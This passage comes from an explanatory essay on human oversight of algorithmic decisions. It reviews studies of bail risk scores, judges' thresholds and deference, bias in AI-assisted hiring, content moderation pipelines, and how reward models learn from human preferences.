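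Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which judges were better. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested several characteristics on only 62 judges, so this difference could be due to chance. Among equally risky defendants, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps in release rates than the score did. Judges who were more accurate than the score were also more likely to produce smaller gaps.

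### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, had the PSA's printout in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses 1,891 of these cases. In each case, the judge decided whether to demand cash bail or release the defendant on a signature.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
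|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose a signature, tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool recommended a signature | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Random assignment makes it possible to compare the judge's errors with and without the score, despite the selective labels problem. Let T be the share of defendants who would be arrested again if released on a signature, M the share whom the judge released that way and who were arrested again, and C the share given cash bail. The M cases are errors. Among defendants given cash bail, T − M would have been arrested again, so the other C − (T − M) did not need it. Adding both kinds of error gives:

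errors = M + C − (T − M) = 2M + C − T

T is unknown, but it should be the same on average in both halves of the trial, so subtracting one half's errors from the other's cancels it out. Seeing the score changed some of the judge's decisions, but the researchers found no significant difference in errors between the two halves.

The score never decided a case alone, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended in every case. They lacked the relevant outcome only where the score recommended release on a signature and the judge required cash bail, so they could calculate a range for how well the score would have performed alone. Even at the favourable end of that range, following the score alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The score was not clearly better or worse than the judge at identifying people who would be arrested again.

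This does not necessarily contradict the study by Angelova and colleagues, because the Dane County comparison does not hold the release rate fixed. In the cases that the judge decided without the tool, the tool recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time and the judge required it 25.2% of the time, according to the table's underlying counts. A harsher cut-off leads to more needless bail even when the tool ranks defendants well. The county's choice of cut-off, which is a matter of values, may therefore explain much of the score's poor performance. The Dane County paper also calculates that the judge alone is clearly preferable if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is preferable.

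Those results cover only about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results. When the score was available, 28% of defendants were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% when it wasn't. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The researchers tentatively suggest that the score was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, and that the bail decision affects the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people. If the 5% estimate is right, even perfect predictions could not have prevented much misconduct.

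### Judges who follow recommendations more often

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute RAND, compared judges by how often they followed recommendations to release. About 15% of judges followed fewer than 40% of these recommendations, and 22% followed more than 70%. Judges who had high rates of following them released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low rates, yet the defendants assigned to them were no more likely to reoffend. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more often.

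These results suggest that many harsh overrides jail people without making the public safer. They are weaker evidence that the tool picks the right people to release, because a judge who follows more recommendations to release is also more lenient. A judge who ignored the score and released more people might have had similar results.

Judges as a group do not seem to defer too much to risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which the influence of Virginia's sentencing tool declined over time, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it. Recommendations still have some effect. Albright suggests in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that this may be because they change how bad the consequences of certain decisions seem to the judge.

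### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

People who distrust a risk score can catch some of its errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers had seen with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

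Nobody had shown the workers the correct scores, so they must have relied on other information about the families. This is evidence of reviewers catching errors in their actual work, rather than mistakes planted in an artificial tool. But overriding a faulty score is easier than improving on a working one, which is what the bail judges were trying to do. The hotline workers may also have had more information, since they had the caller's account, while the bail judges mostly had the same few pages as the tool's operators.

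### Worse predictions or different aims?

A judge can be right to overrule a risk score even when doing so leads to more misconduct. Suppose a judge must release one of two defendants and detain the other. One has a 20% risk of misconduct and looks after small children alone, while the other has a 15% risk and no dependants. Suppose also that the harm from misconduct is 100, the harm from detaining the parent is 30, and the harm from detaining the other defendant is 10. The expected harm is 20 + 10 = 30 if the judge releases the parent and 15 + 30 = 45 if the judge releases the other defendant. The judge should therefore release the parent, but this decision would count as a mistake in a study that measures only misconduct.

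In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law does not allow this reasoning, because judges may consider a defendant's circumstances only if they affect the risk of misconduct. By that standard, 90% of the judges did worse than the score would have. It is harder to tell whether these judges mispredicted risk or knowingly pursued other aims, and the researchers ran several tests to find out.

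Judges might care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, but 91% still did worse than the score when each kind was weighted by its estimated cost to society. Favouring certain defendants does not explain the results either. When defendants were grouped by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse within every group. Nor does concern for racial equality explain the results, since the more accurate judges tended to be fairer.

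These tests can't rule out every other aim a judge might have. For example, a judge who favours parents would release riskier parents within each racial group, age group and so on, and look inaccurate in all of them. But the judges usually decided from a short report before meeting the defendant, so they may often have known too little about the defendant's family to act on that preference. The judges' reaction to unrelated violent cases is even harder to explain as a deliberate aim, because it disappeared within a few shifts.

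Another study assumes less about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan, using data on different bail judges, estimated that at least 20% make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The estimate holds even if the judges' other aims are unknown. Because 20% is a minimum, it is compatible with the 90% figure. It is also safer evidence that judges are wrong about the facts and don't merely disagree with the score.

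Sentencing judges have more freedom, since they can legally consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Reoffending alone is therefore a poor measure of whether their overrides are right. In Stevenson and Doleac's data from Virginia, judges tended to depart from the tool's advice in favour of employed defendants, which may reflect a legitimate view of how much they would lose by going to prison. Judges also tended to give Black defendants longer sentences than the advice implied, which no legitimate aim of sentencing explains.

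## Do reviewers apply values of their own?

A judge who releases riskier defendants because they have jobs may be applying a value, or may mistakenly believe that employed people never miss court. To show that reviewers supply judgment in the narrow sense, researchers have to rule out explanations like the second.

Suppose two judges agree that a defendant has a 15% risk of misconduct, but one releases the defendant and the other demands bail. They must be using different thresholds. If values explain the difference, each judge should use roughly the same threshold next week, and should be able to defend it by pointing to something that matters, such as the harm that jail does to a family. The threshold should also not change just because the model's output does. The division of labour between models and people requires the reviewer to add an independent payoff to the model's prediction,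 and a reviewer whose threshold moves with the output is not doing that.

### What a risk score does to the weight of risk

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tested this with 2,140 people recruited online in the United States. About half considered criminal defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applicants for government home-improvement loans. Detention prevents some misconduct but takes away people's liberty, and refusing loans prevents some defaults but denies help to low-income households. The risk score was a percentage with no recommended action.

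If people detain more defendants after seeing a score, they may have changed their estimate of the risk or the weight they give to it. Two earlier experiments on sentencing could not separate these effects. Green and Chen had a quarter of the participants only estimate risks and the others only make decisions, because asking people to estimate risk might make them think harder about it when deciding. They showed the score to half of the participants. For each defendant or applicant, they averaged the estimates separately with and without the score, and used these averages as the risk that the deciders perceived. They could then compare decisions made with and without the score at the same perceived risk.

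The score made people's estimates more accurate, but it also changed what they did at a given level of perceived risk. In the loan setting, participants became more reluctant to lend at every level. They gave 8.3% less aid than they would have if the score had changed only their estimates. In the pretrial setting, participants reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

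Part of the pretrial result could occur without any change in values. People who see no score probably disagree widely about the same defendant, so some will release a defendant whom the average participant considers dangerous. A shared score would bring their estimates closer together, so their decisions would follow the average estimate more closely even if everyone's threshold stayed the same. This explanation doesn't easily fit the loan result, where people became more cautious about low risks as well as high ones.

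The participants were also laypeople whose decisions affected nobody, so professionals may react differently. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and finds that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. A score that people ignore is unlikely to change how they weigh a case. But Green and Chen point to research in which prompting financial professionals to think about risk also made them more cautious, and experience did not prevent this effect.

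None of this shows that the new weighting was worse. Perhaps participants had cared too little about defaults before they saw the score. Green and Chen object that a government could buy a tool to improve its predictions and end up with a stricter lending policy that nobody had debated.

### The same prediction, with a recommendation added

Many reviewers see both a risk score and a recommended action. Kentucky's bail courts offer a rare chance to separate their effects. In early 2011, court officers could tell a judge over the phone whether the state's tool rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. From June, a new law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for the others. The tool calculated risk the same way as before. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

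Albright found that after the new law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. The law should have had little effect if recommendations matter only because they convey predictions.

Part of this rise could be due to the predictions, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already considering it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself made judges 30–40% more likely to choose no money bail for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, an increase of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Albright also found a rise of about 15 percentage points, from 66%, in the chance of avoiding money bail for defendants who faced only minor charges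 and had none of the tool's risk factors, even though judges learned almost nothing new about them from the label "low risk".

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a lenient mistake less damaging to the judge. When a release goes wrong, the public can see the mistake, but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Albright says in McKay (2025), *Who decides?*, that the legislature may now take some of the blame for a wrong release. In the threshold formula, a wrong release then carries less weight for the judge, so the threshold for demanding bail rises and the judge releases more people at the same estimated risk.

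The results fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure judges' fear of blame. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it came from an elected legislature, which is a respectable reason, or because it saved them from having to give their own reasons. Under any of these explanations, judges changed their threshold even though their information had barely changed.

It is also unclear which threshold better expressed the judges' values. If they had been demanding bail partly to protect themselves, their earlier decisions reflected concern for their own careers as well as for defendants and the public. The recommendation may have let some of them do what they already thought was right.

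Removing a recommendation may have the opposite effect. Albright cites research by Hausman on American immigration detention, in which release rates fell by half after the authorities stopped their tool from recommending release. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the effects of the two changes.

### When going against advice has a price

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this kind of influence in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They assume that a mistake is worse for the reviewer if it goes against the recommendation. The reason could be institutional, as when a bad outcome leads to an audit and the reviewer has to explain the override. It could also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains and may judge a loss against what would have happened if they had followed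 the advice.

Suppose that needlessly detaining a defendant does 1 unit of harm to society, and releasing someone who then commits misconduct does 4. A judge who shares these values should detain when the risk of misconduct is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Suppose also that losses feel 2.25 times as bad to the judge as equal gains feel good. Releasing someone against advice then feels like 9 units of harm if the defendant commits misconduct, and needlessly detaining someone against advice feels like 2.25.

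| Recommendation | Felt cost of needless detention | Felt cost of a release that goes wrong | Judge detains above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Detain | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Release | 2.25 | 4 | 36% |

For example, a judge might put a defendant's risk at 15% after considering everything, including anything the tool's recommendation reveals. The expected loss to society is 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 from release and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 from detention, so the judge should release the defendant. But if the tool recommends detention, the judge feels an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 from release, and so detains the defendant.

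The judge in this example has good values and estimates the risk correctly, so the mistake comes entirely from the penalty for disagreeing with the recommendation. That penalty also wastes private information, because a judge who learns something reassuring about a defendant may still not act on it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than no recommendation.

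They also expect the risk of going against advice to be uneven in practice. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against advice will probably not be sued, while one who skips a recommended test might be. Cautious advice could therefore be especially hard to reject. However, Kentucky's recommendations had a large effect even though they pointed towards leniency.

The conclusion that this influence is harmful depends on the reviewer already sharing the designer's values. If a judge puts too little weight on avoiding needless detention, a recommendation to release can improve the decision by reducing the influence of the judge's own values. Kentucky's legislature presumably hoped for this.

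### Fair and discriminatory advice

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They measured the participants' preferences before showing them any advice, which makes it possible to see whether those preferences persist afterward.

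The applicants were 528 members of the public. They added up numbers for five minutes and then received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much of the money to return. The researchers trained AI models to use personal characteristics to predict who would do well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" models used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

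Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. One group had no AI, another had a fair AI, and the third had a generic AI. Hiring professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the applicant had returned more money. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, people followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair one. Neither group followed its AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the AI's advice.

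| Advice | Gender bias in choices | Nationality bias in choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | In favour of women | In favour of Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear bias | Not reduced |
| Generic AI | In favour of men | In favour of Germans |

The Commission's summaries emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers largely ignored the AI, while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow unfair advice as fair advice. Both are right, since the AI influenced each choice only modestly, but enough to turn a bias towards women into a bias towards men, and the reviewers did not filter it out.

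The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices by the same amount whether they had a fair AI, a generic AI or none. They had said which kinds of applicant they favoured before making any choices, and both Italians and Germans tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people bring stable preferences to a decision and that the model's output does not displace them.

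These stable preferences may not have been values. Someone who chose a compatriot may simply have predicted that the compatriot would solve more sums or return more money. The experiment paid people for predicting this correctly, so their choices mixed beliefs about performance with any wish to favour a group. Stated preferences were also an imperfect guide, since 51% of people said they preferred men, yet the choices made without AI favoured women.

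Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the participants. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent a profession, but their answers count against the expectation that reviewers will apply independent moral judgment. They did claim to add an ability to assess an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities, which are mostly private information.

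### Believing the advice that fits

Reviewers can also bring prejudice into a decision through selective adherence, which means following advice when it matches a stereotype and resisting it when it does not. In an experiment on assessing teachers, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. They did this about equally with predictions from an algorithm and from a human expert, so the problem is not specific to AI.

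*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) found a similar pattern among 554 Americans who estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again. The risk tool did not use race, but participants could see each defendant's race. When the tool's score suggested a higher risk, it raised people's estimates 25.9% more for Black defendants. People were also 36.4% more likely to give an estimate above the score if the defendant was Black.

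These participants only made predictions, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. The bias therefore affected their estimates of the facts, even though an observer who saw only decisions based on those estimates might conclude that they valued some defendants' liberty less. Something similar may happen among professionals. In an earlier sentencing experiment that Green and Chen describe, 340 judges decided invented cases. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a rich one. Because the judges didn't report their estimates of risk, the experiment can't show whether the assessment changed their beliefs or their priorities.

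A judge might defend being consistently lenient towards poor defendants, or even severe towards everyone, but it is much harder to defend trusting the same tool more when it confirms a suspicion about a particular group.

### Thresholds that advice does not erase

Judges in Kentucky continued to apply their own thresholds despite the recommendations. After the increase, they still imposed harsher terms on about half of the defendants for whom the law recommended no money bail. *Disparate Interactions* also cites an earlier analysis of the same law, in which the rate of release without financial conditions rose only to 35% and then drifted back towards its old level. That analysis used a different measure and a broader set of cases than Albright's, but it too suggests that many judges continued to weigh risk in their own way. The rates alone cannot show whether these judges were trying to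 protect the public or to avoid criticism.

Judges' treatment of young offenders is a more convincing example of a value. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Stevenson and Doleac's finding that judges were less willing to accept harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older ones. Risk tools typically count youth as a sign that someone will reoffend, while courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge can accept the prediction and still think that a young person deserves a lighter sentence. This view is stable, shared by other judges, and easy to state in public. Stevenson and Doleac inferred the motive from the pattern of decisions, so they can't rule out that some judges also doubted the predictions.

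Reviewers can have real values that their institution would rather they did not have. A loan officer may believe that refusing a poor family is worse than the bank's figures imply, and a better prediction of default would not change that belief. Better predictions would not change less attractive values either. If some of the Commission's participants wanted to favour their compatriots, that was also a value of their own, and human review let them act on it. Evidence that reviewers have their own values is therefore not necessarily a reason to want reviewers.

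### Whose values should count?

If reviewers apply their own values, the outcome depends on who handles the case. Bail judges who see similar defendants release very different shares of them, and it is hard to explain to a defendant why it should matter which judge was on duty. The best argument for accepting this inconsistency is that someone inside an institution should be able to refuse when its values are bad, a protection that a threshold set by the institution can't provide. But the people Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed did not want that role, and an employee who takes it on may suffer for it.

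In public decisions, reviewers have a strong reason to use the values that a legislature has chosen. Albright calculates that, to match what judges were already doing, Kentucky would have recommended leniency only for scores below 4. It instead recommended leniency for scores below 14. Judges could disagree with this policy, but lawmakers had adopted it openly, whereas the shift towards caution in Green and Chen's loan experiment was accidental. The law can also determine which outcomes reviewers may consider. New York, unlike most states, does not let judges weigh how dangerous a defendant is when they set bail, so a judge there who demanded bail to prevent a new crime would be applying a value that the law excludes.

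However, if the institution's values should decide, the institution can try to write them down once for software to apply, as Bank A could with its threshold. The reviewer may still be needed to notice facts that affect the stakes, such as a defendant's two small children, but the institution would decide how much those facts count.

In medicine, the patient often makes the final decision. Two patients with the same risk of cancer may reasonably make different choices about a biopsy, because one dreads the procedure and the other would find it harder to live with the uncertainty. A doctor who applies a personal risk threshold to both will make the wrong choice for at least one of them. The doctor has to find out what each patient cares about, which takes skill in asking and listening more than firm views about biopsies.

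This works less well for bail and lending. Almost every defendant wants to go home and almost every applicant wants the loan, so their wishes can't set the threshold. The decision also affects possible victims and other borrowers. Defendants and applicants can still explain how much harm a refusal would cause, but reviewers in the experiments had no chance to ask them. Green and Chen's participants read short profiles, and the Commission's professionals saw a table of six characteristics.

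## What is left to judge once people have written the rules?

A bank can settle its values in advance by writing down what each kind of mistake costs. Social media companies try something similar when they write policies on what users may post. Software and moderators then apply those policies to far more posts than any staff could debate. A company makes a value judgment when it writes a rule, such as one that bans threats of violence but allows news reports about them. Whoever decides whether a particular post is a threat or a report may have to make another.

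### From a flag to a final ruling

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual path of a post. Software scans it, and the platform removes it immediately if the software rates it as very likely to break the rules. Trained moderators judge less certain cases, posts that users report, and appeals. At Meta, which owns Facebook, a hard case can go to the company's policy experts and then to the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta.

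The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) follows one post through nearly all of these stages. In May 2023, days after former prime minister Imran Khan was arrested, a small Urdu-language news outlet posted a video of a politician addressing Pakistan's parliament. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), the politician said that conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged".

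Between June and September, Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times. Ordinary reviewers looked at two of the resulting reports. One found no violation, and the other found that it broke the policy on violence and incitement. The post stayed up in the meantime because the outlet belonged to Meta's cross-check programme, which gives some accounts an extra level of review. Meta's experts then decided that the post was allowed, and the Board agreed in April 2024.

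The Board's reasons combine facts with values. Experts told it that Pakistani politicians often use provocative language, and the speaker had counted himself among those who should be "sacrificed". A reviewer who didn't know this could easily take the speech literally. But the Board also held that political speech before an election deserves especially strong protection, which is a view about how bad a wrong removal would be. It is unclear whether the two reviewers disagreed about the facts or the values.

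Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong, at least by the Oversight Board's standard. Two reviewers read a news report on the Taliban as praise. The Board ruled that Meta should have allowed the report, but said it understood the reviewers' mistake because Meta had not made clear how its ban on praise fitted with its permission to report. More careful reviewers might have made the same mistake, since the unclear rules were partly the cause.

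### Automated decisions and human appeals

The digital rights group EFF wrote in 2026 that automated moderation had become the "new norm", while safeguards such as transparency and due process lagged behind. The best-known figures are old and provide little information about who makes decisions. Meta said in 2020 that its AI tools had found about 95% of the hate speech it removed, before any user reported it. That figure measures detection, so it doesn't show how many removals a person approved.

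The European Union's Digital Services Act allows platforms to automate their first decision. If a user appeals, qualified staff must supervise the decision on the appeal, and the platform may not make that decision solely by automated means.

*Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) gives several reasons for involving people, including correcting errors, offering users explanations they can understand, and making someone accountable. It also cites legal scholars Griffin and Stallman, who argue that accountability alone doesn't require a person, because the act already makes platforms liable and subjects them to regulators.

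A moderator who glances at the software's verdict and accepts it might satisfy the rule's wording, so the rule does not guarantee an independent second opinion. The protection it offers depends partly on how much such verdicts influence moderators.

### Moderators who see the model's reasons

Calabrese and colleagues tested this with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts for hate speech: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the offending words marked and labelled. The researchers presented a tenth of the posts as violations when they were not, and gave wrong reasons for another tenth.

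The marked words saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of their time, while the general rules saved none. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed their accuracy, even on harmless posts that the explanation called hateful. The result for harmless posts is more reassuring than overall accuracy, which is not very informative because 90% of the posts were violations and anyone who always answered "violation" would have scored 90%. However, the researchers used crowdworkers' answers as the correct ones, so some of the moderators' errors may have been justified disagreements.

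These moderators knew their policy well, whereas Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations changed crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar contrast across other fields. Nine studies in the survey reported automation bias and four did not, and the evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Experts can still be affected, as the radiologists described earlier were.

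People may defer much more when several answers seem reasonable. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in excerpts from community discussions, for example about why people got vaccinated. When the five people labelling each excerpt worked without suggestions, a majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81–87% when other workers saw GPT-4's labels first. Workers who saw the suggestions were no faster and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those who didn't, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. Deciding whether a remark expresses "mistrust" resembles deciding whether a joke is harassment, though the study did not test moderation.

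Advice can also change which arguments people find persuasive. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 people judged disputes between customers and businesses on a Chinese review site. Half saw suggestions labelled as coming from AI, but the researchers had written them based on the verdicts of the site's users. The suggestions made people less swayed by a business's offers of compensation or use of technical language, but more swayed by appeals to platform rules and by links that led nowhere. One participant assumed that the AI had checked the links. The study compared ten kinds of argument with few participants, so some of these effects may be due to chance.

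There is little evidence from moderators' everyday work, partly because platforms do not publish data on individual moderators' performance. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) offers a way to study the question without an experiment. It compares Wikipedia edits whose risk scores fall just above and just below the cut-off for a flag. These edits are nearly alike, so a jump at the cut-off in how often moderators undo them would show the flag's influence. Researchers could make the same comparison on any platform that shared its scores.

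### Rules for when to trust the model

People can also use what they know before the model processes any posts. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowdworkers to choose keywords for identifying comments on which they trusted a model to recognise abuse. The system then reported a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the model classified it as toxic. For example, the word "you" appears in many harmless comments, but the model was good at detecting when it was part of a personal attack.

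Lai and colleagues measured precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. The workers' rules made the model more precise both on Wikipedia comments, which resembled its training data, and on Reddit comments, which didn't. The combination also beat keyword rules without a model on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, because the model was much weaker there. One common swear word was a reliable sign of abuse on Wikipedia but not on Reddit, where people often use it harmlessly.

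The study left out toxic comments that the rules missed, so it can't show whether the rules caught enough abuse. It does show that a person can contribute without reviewing individual decisions. The study used an old model, but newer models also have to handle communities that use the same words differently.

### Models that disagree, and people who do too

Today's language models can apply a written policy without being trained on thousands of examples. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared them with trained reviewers in two policy areas, using experts' verdicts as the right answers. It scored both on F1, a measure that rewards finding violations without raising false alarms.

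| Who decides | Difference in F1 from one trained reviewer, in points |
|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.4 and +2.7 |
| Majority of three models | −1.8 and −0.6 |

Three models together were almost as good as one reviewer, but three reviewers were clearly better than either. The three models are already a serious alternative for a platform that can afford only one reviewer per post.

Models do much worse when moderators disagree. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. It describes about one in seven cases as disputed, meaning that one moderator reversed another. But that figure is a share of actions, and each disputed comment involves at least two actions, so at most about 8% of comments were disputed.

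Many disputes had nothing to do with values. Bots took 44% of all actions, and in disputes that began with a bot's action and ended with a person's, the bot had usually removed something that the person restored. One filter deleted a comment with the word "entrenched" because it contains "tren", a string the community used to catch posts on a banned topic. Trolling and harassment made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones, perhaps because judging them can depend on what the writer meant.

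The best of six models scored 0.61 on cases that people had decided without dispute and about 0.51 on cases where people had disagreed, when guessing would score about 0.5. The models were small or are now old, and they were given the comment and the community's rules but not the conversation. Moderators removed many comments only because they were removing a whole thread, which no model could have predicted from the comment. The low scores therefore reflect missing information as well as poor judgment.

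The last moderator's decision counted as the right answer for a disputed comment. Moderators who reversed a colleague had been in the role 51 days longer on average, which is weak evidence that they were right.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had two models apply the written policy of the social network Bluesky. When the models disagreed, two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better. The researchers' agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A human reviewer can therefore settle such a case, but another reviewer might well have decided it the other way.

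### Same comment, different threshold

In Barnoy (2026), *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, 863 registered users judged ten real comments from a news site. The site's AI had chosen whether to publish each comment immediately or hold it for approval, and a professional moderator had made the final decision. The AI published seven of the comments and the professionals allowed five. The AI and the professionals agreed on six of the ten. They disagreed on both examples of hate speech: the AI published one that the professionals rejected and held one that they allowed. Users chose to publish about two-thirds of the time and agreed with the AI more often than with the professionals.

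The users' reasons help separate facts from values. In 38% of their decisions to publish, they said the comment was not toxic. In another 35%, they said it was toxic but not enough to justify removal, and in 8% they appealed to free speech. Users who gave either of the last two reasons might agree with the professionals about what a comment means and still want a higher threshold for removing it.

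Ten comments are too few to show which kinds of abuse are most contested, and users saw them without the surrounding conversation. Agreeing with users also doesn't make the AI right, because most users never have to deal with the consequences of leaving an abusive comment up.

### Predicting what people would decide

The economists' division of labour assumes that working out payoffs is not itself a prediction problem. But a person's verdict is also an unknown fact, and a model can learn to predict it. The developers of chatbots do this on a large scale with reward models, which they train in the following way:

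1. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model to give every answer a score, so that the answers people chose tend to score higher.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that get high scores.

A common formula turns the scores of answers A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

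Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that nobody has compared. Its score serves much the same purpose as the payoff in the expected-payoff formula, but a model predicts it. The assumption is therefore not true in general. People still supply the comparisons, but they do so beforehand, so nobody has to be present when the chatbot answers.

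The same method can mislead when people want different things. Suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer a blunt answer and the other 40 a gentle one. The reward model will correctly give the blunt answer a slightly higher score. A chatbot trained only to raise that score will then be blunt every time, and 40 people will never get the answer they want. The prediction is right, but it doesn't settle whether the majority should decide for everyone. Likewise, if a moderation model correctly predicts that 60% of moderators would remove a post, the platform still has to decide whether 60% is enough to remove it.

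Raters can also be wrong about the facts. If they choose a false answer because it sounds convincing, the reward model learns their mistake as if it were a preference, and the chatbot learns to sound convincing. The crowdworkers who changed their minds after reading wrong explanations would pass on their errors this way.

The problem gets worse if raters have already seen a model's suggestions. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 when measured against the labels of crowdworkers who worked without suggestions, and 0.79 when measured against the labels of those who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from the people's labels. One rare theme, "basing decisions on data", went from 4 excerpts to 19. A developer who trained a new model on the second set of labels would partly be training it to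 predict GPT-4's labels. Explanations may add to this effect, since *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) found that people who saw a model's explanations agreed more with its labels.

Predictions of human judgment also depend on past judgments. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that language models rely on a distorted picture of how people used words in the past, while moderators have to deal with how a community uses them now. If an insult becomes a term of affection, or an ordinary word becomes a code for a slur, predictions based on old judgments will be wrong. People then have to make new judgments, which can be used to correct the model.

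### Finding the cases that need a person

If models handle routine posts well and contested ones badly, it helps to be able to tell them apart. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes an approach in which models decide easy cases and give a human expert reasons in hard ones.

*AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025) suggests a way to choose which posts people should review. 1,854 American adults and three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, compared pairs of invented posts and chose the one more likely to break a policy. When both posts used the same slur or neither used one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer than for other pairs, and the models also produced much longer reasoning. A platform could therefore send a post to a person when a model produces unusually long reasoning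 about it.

But two posts may be hard to rank even when each is easy to judge, as when both contain the same slur and any moderator would remove them. The test also can't detect posts that a model gets wrong quickly, such as a figurative threat that it confidently classifies as literal.

### New cases, appeals and revised rules

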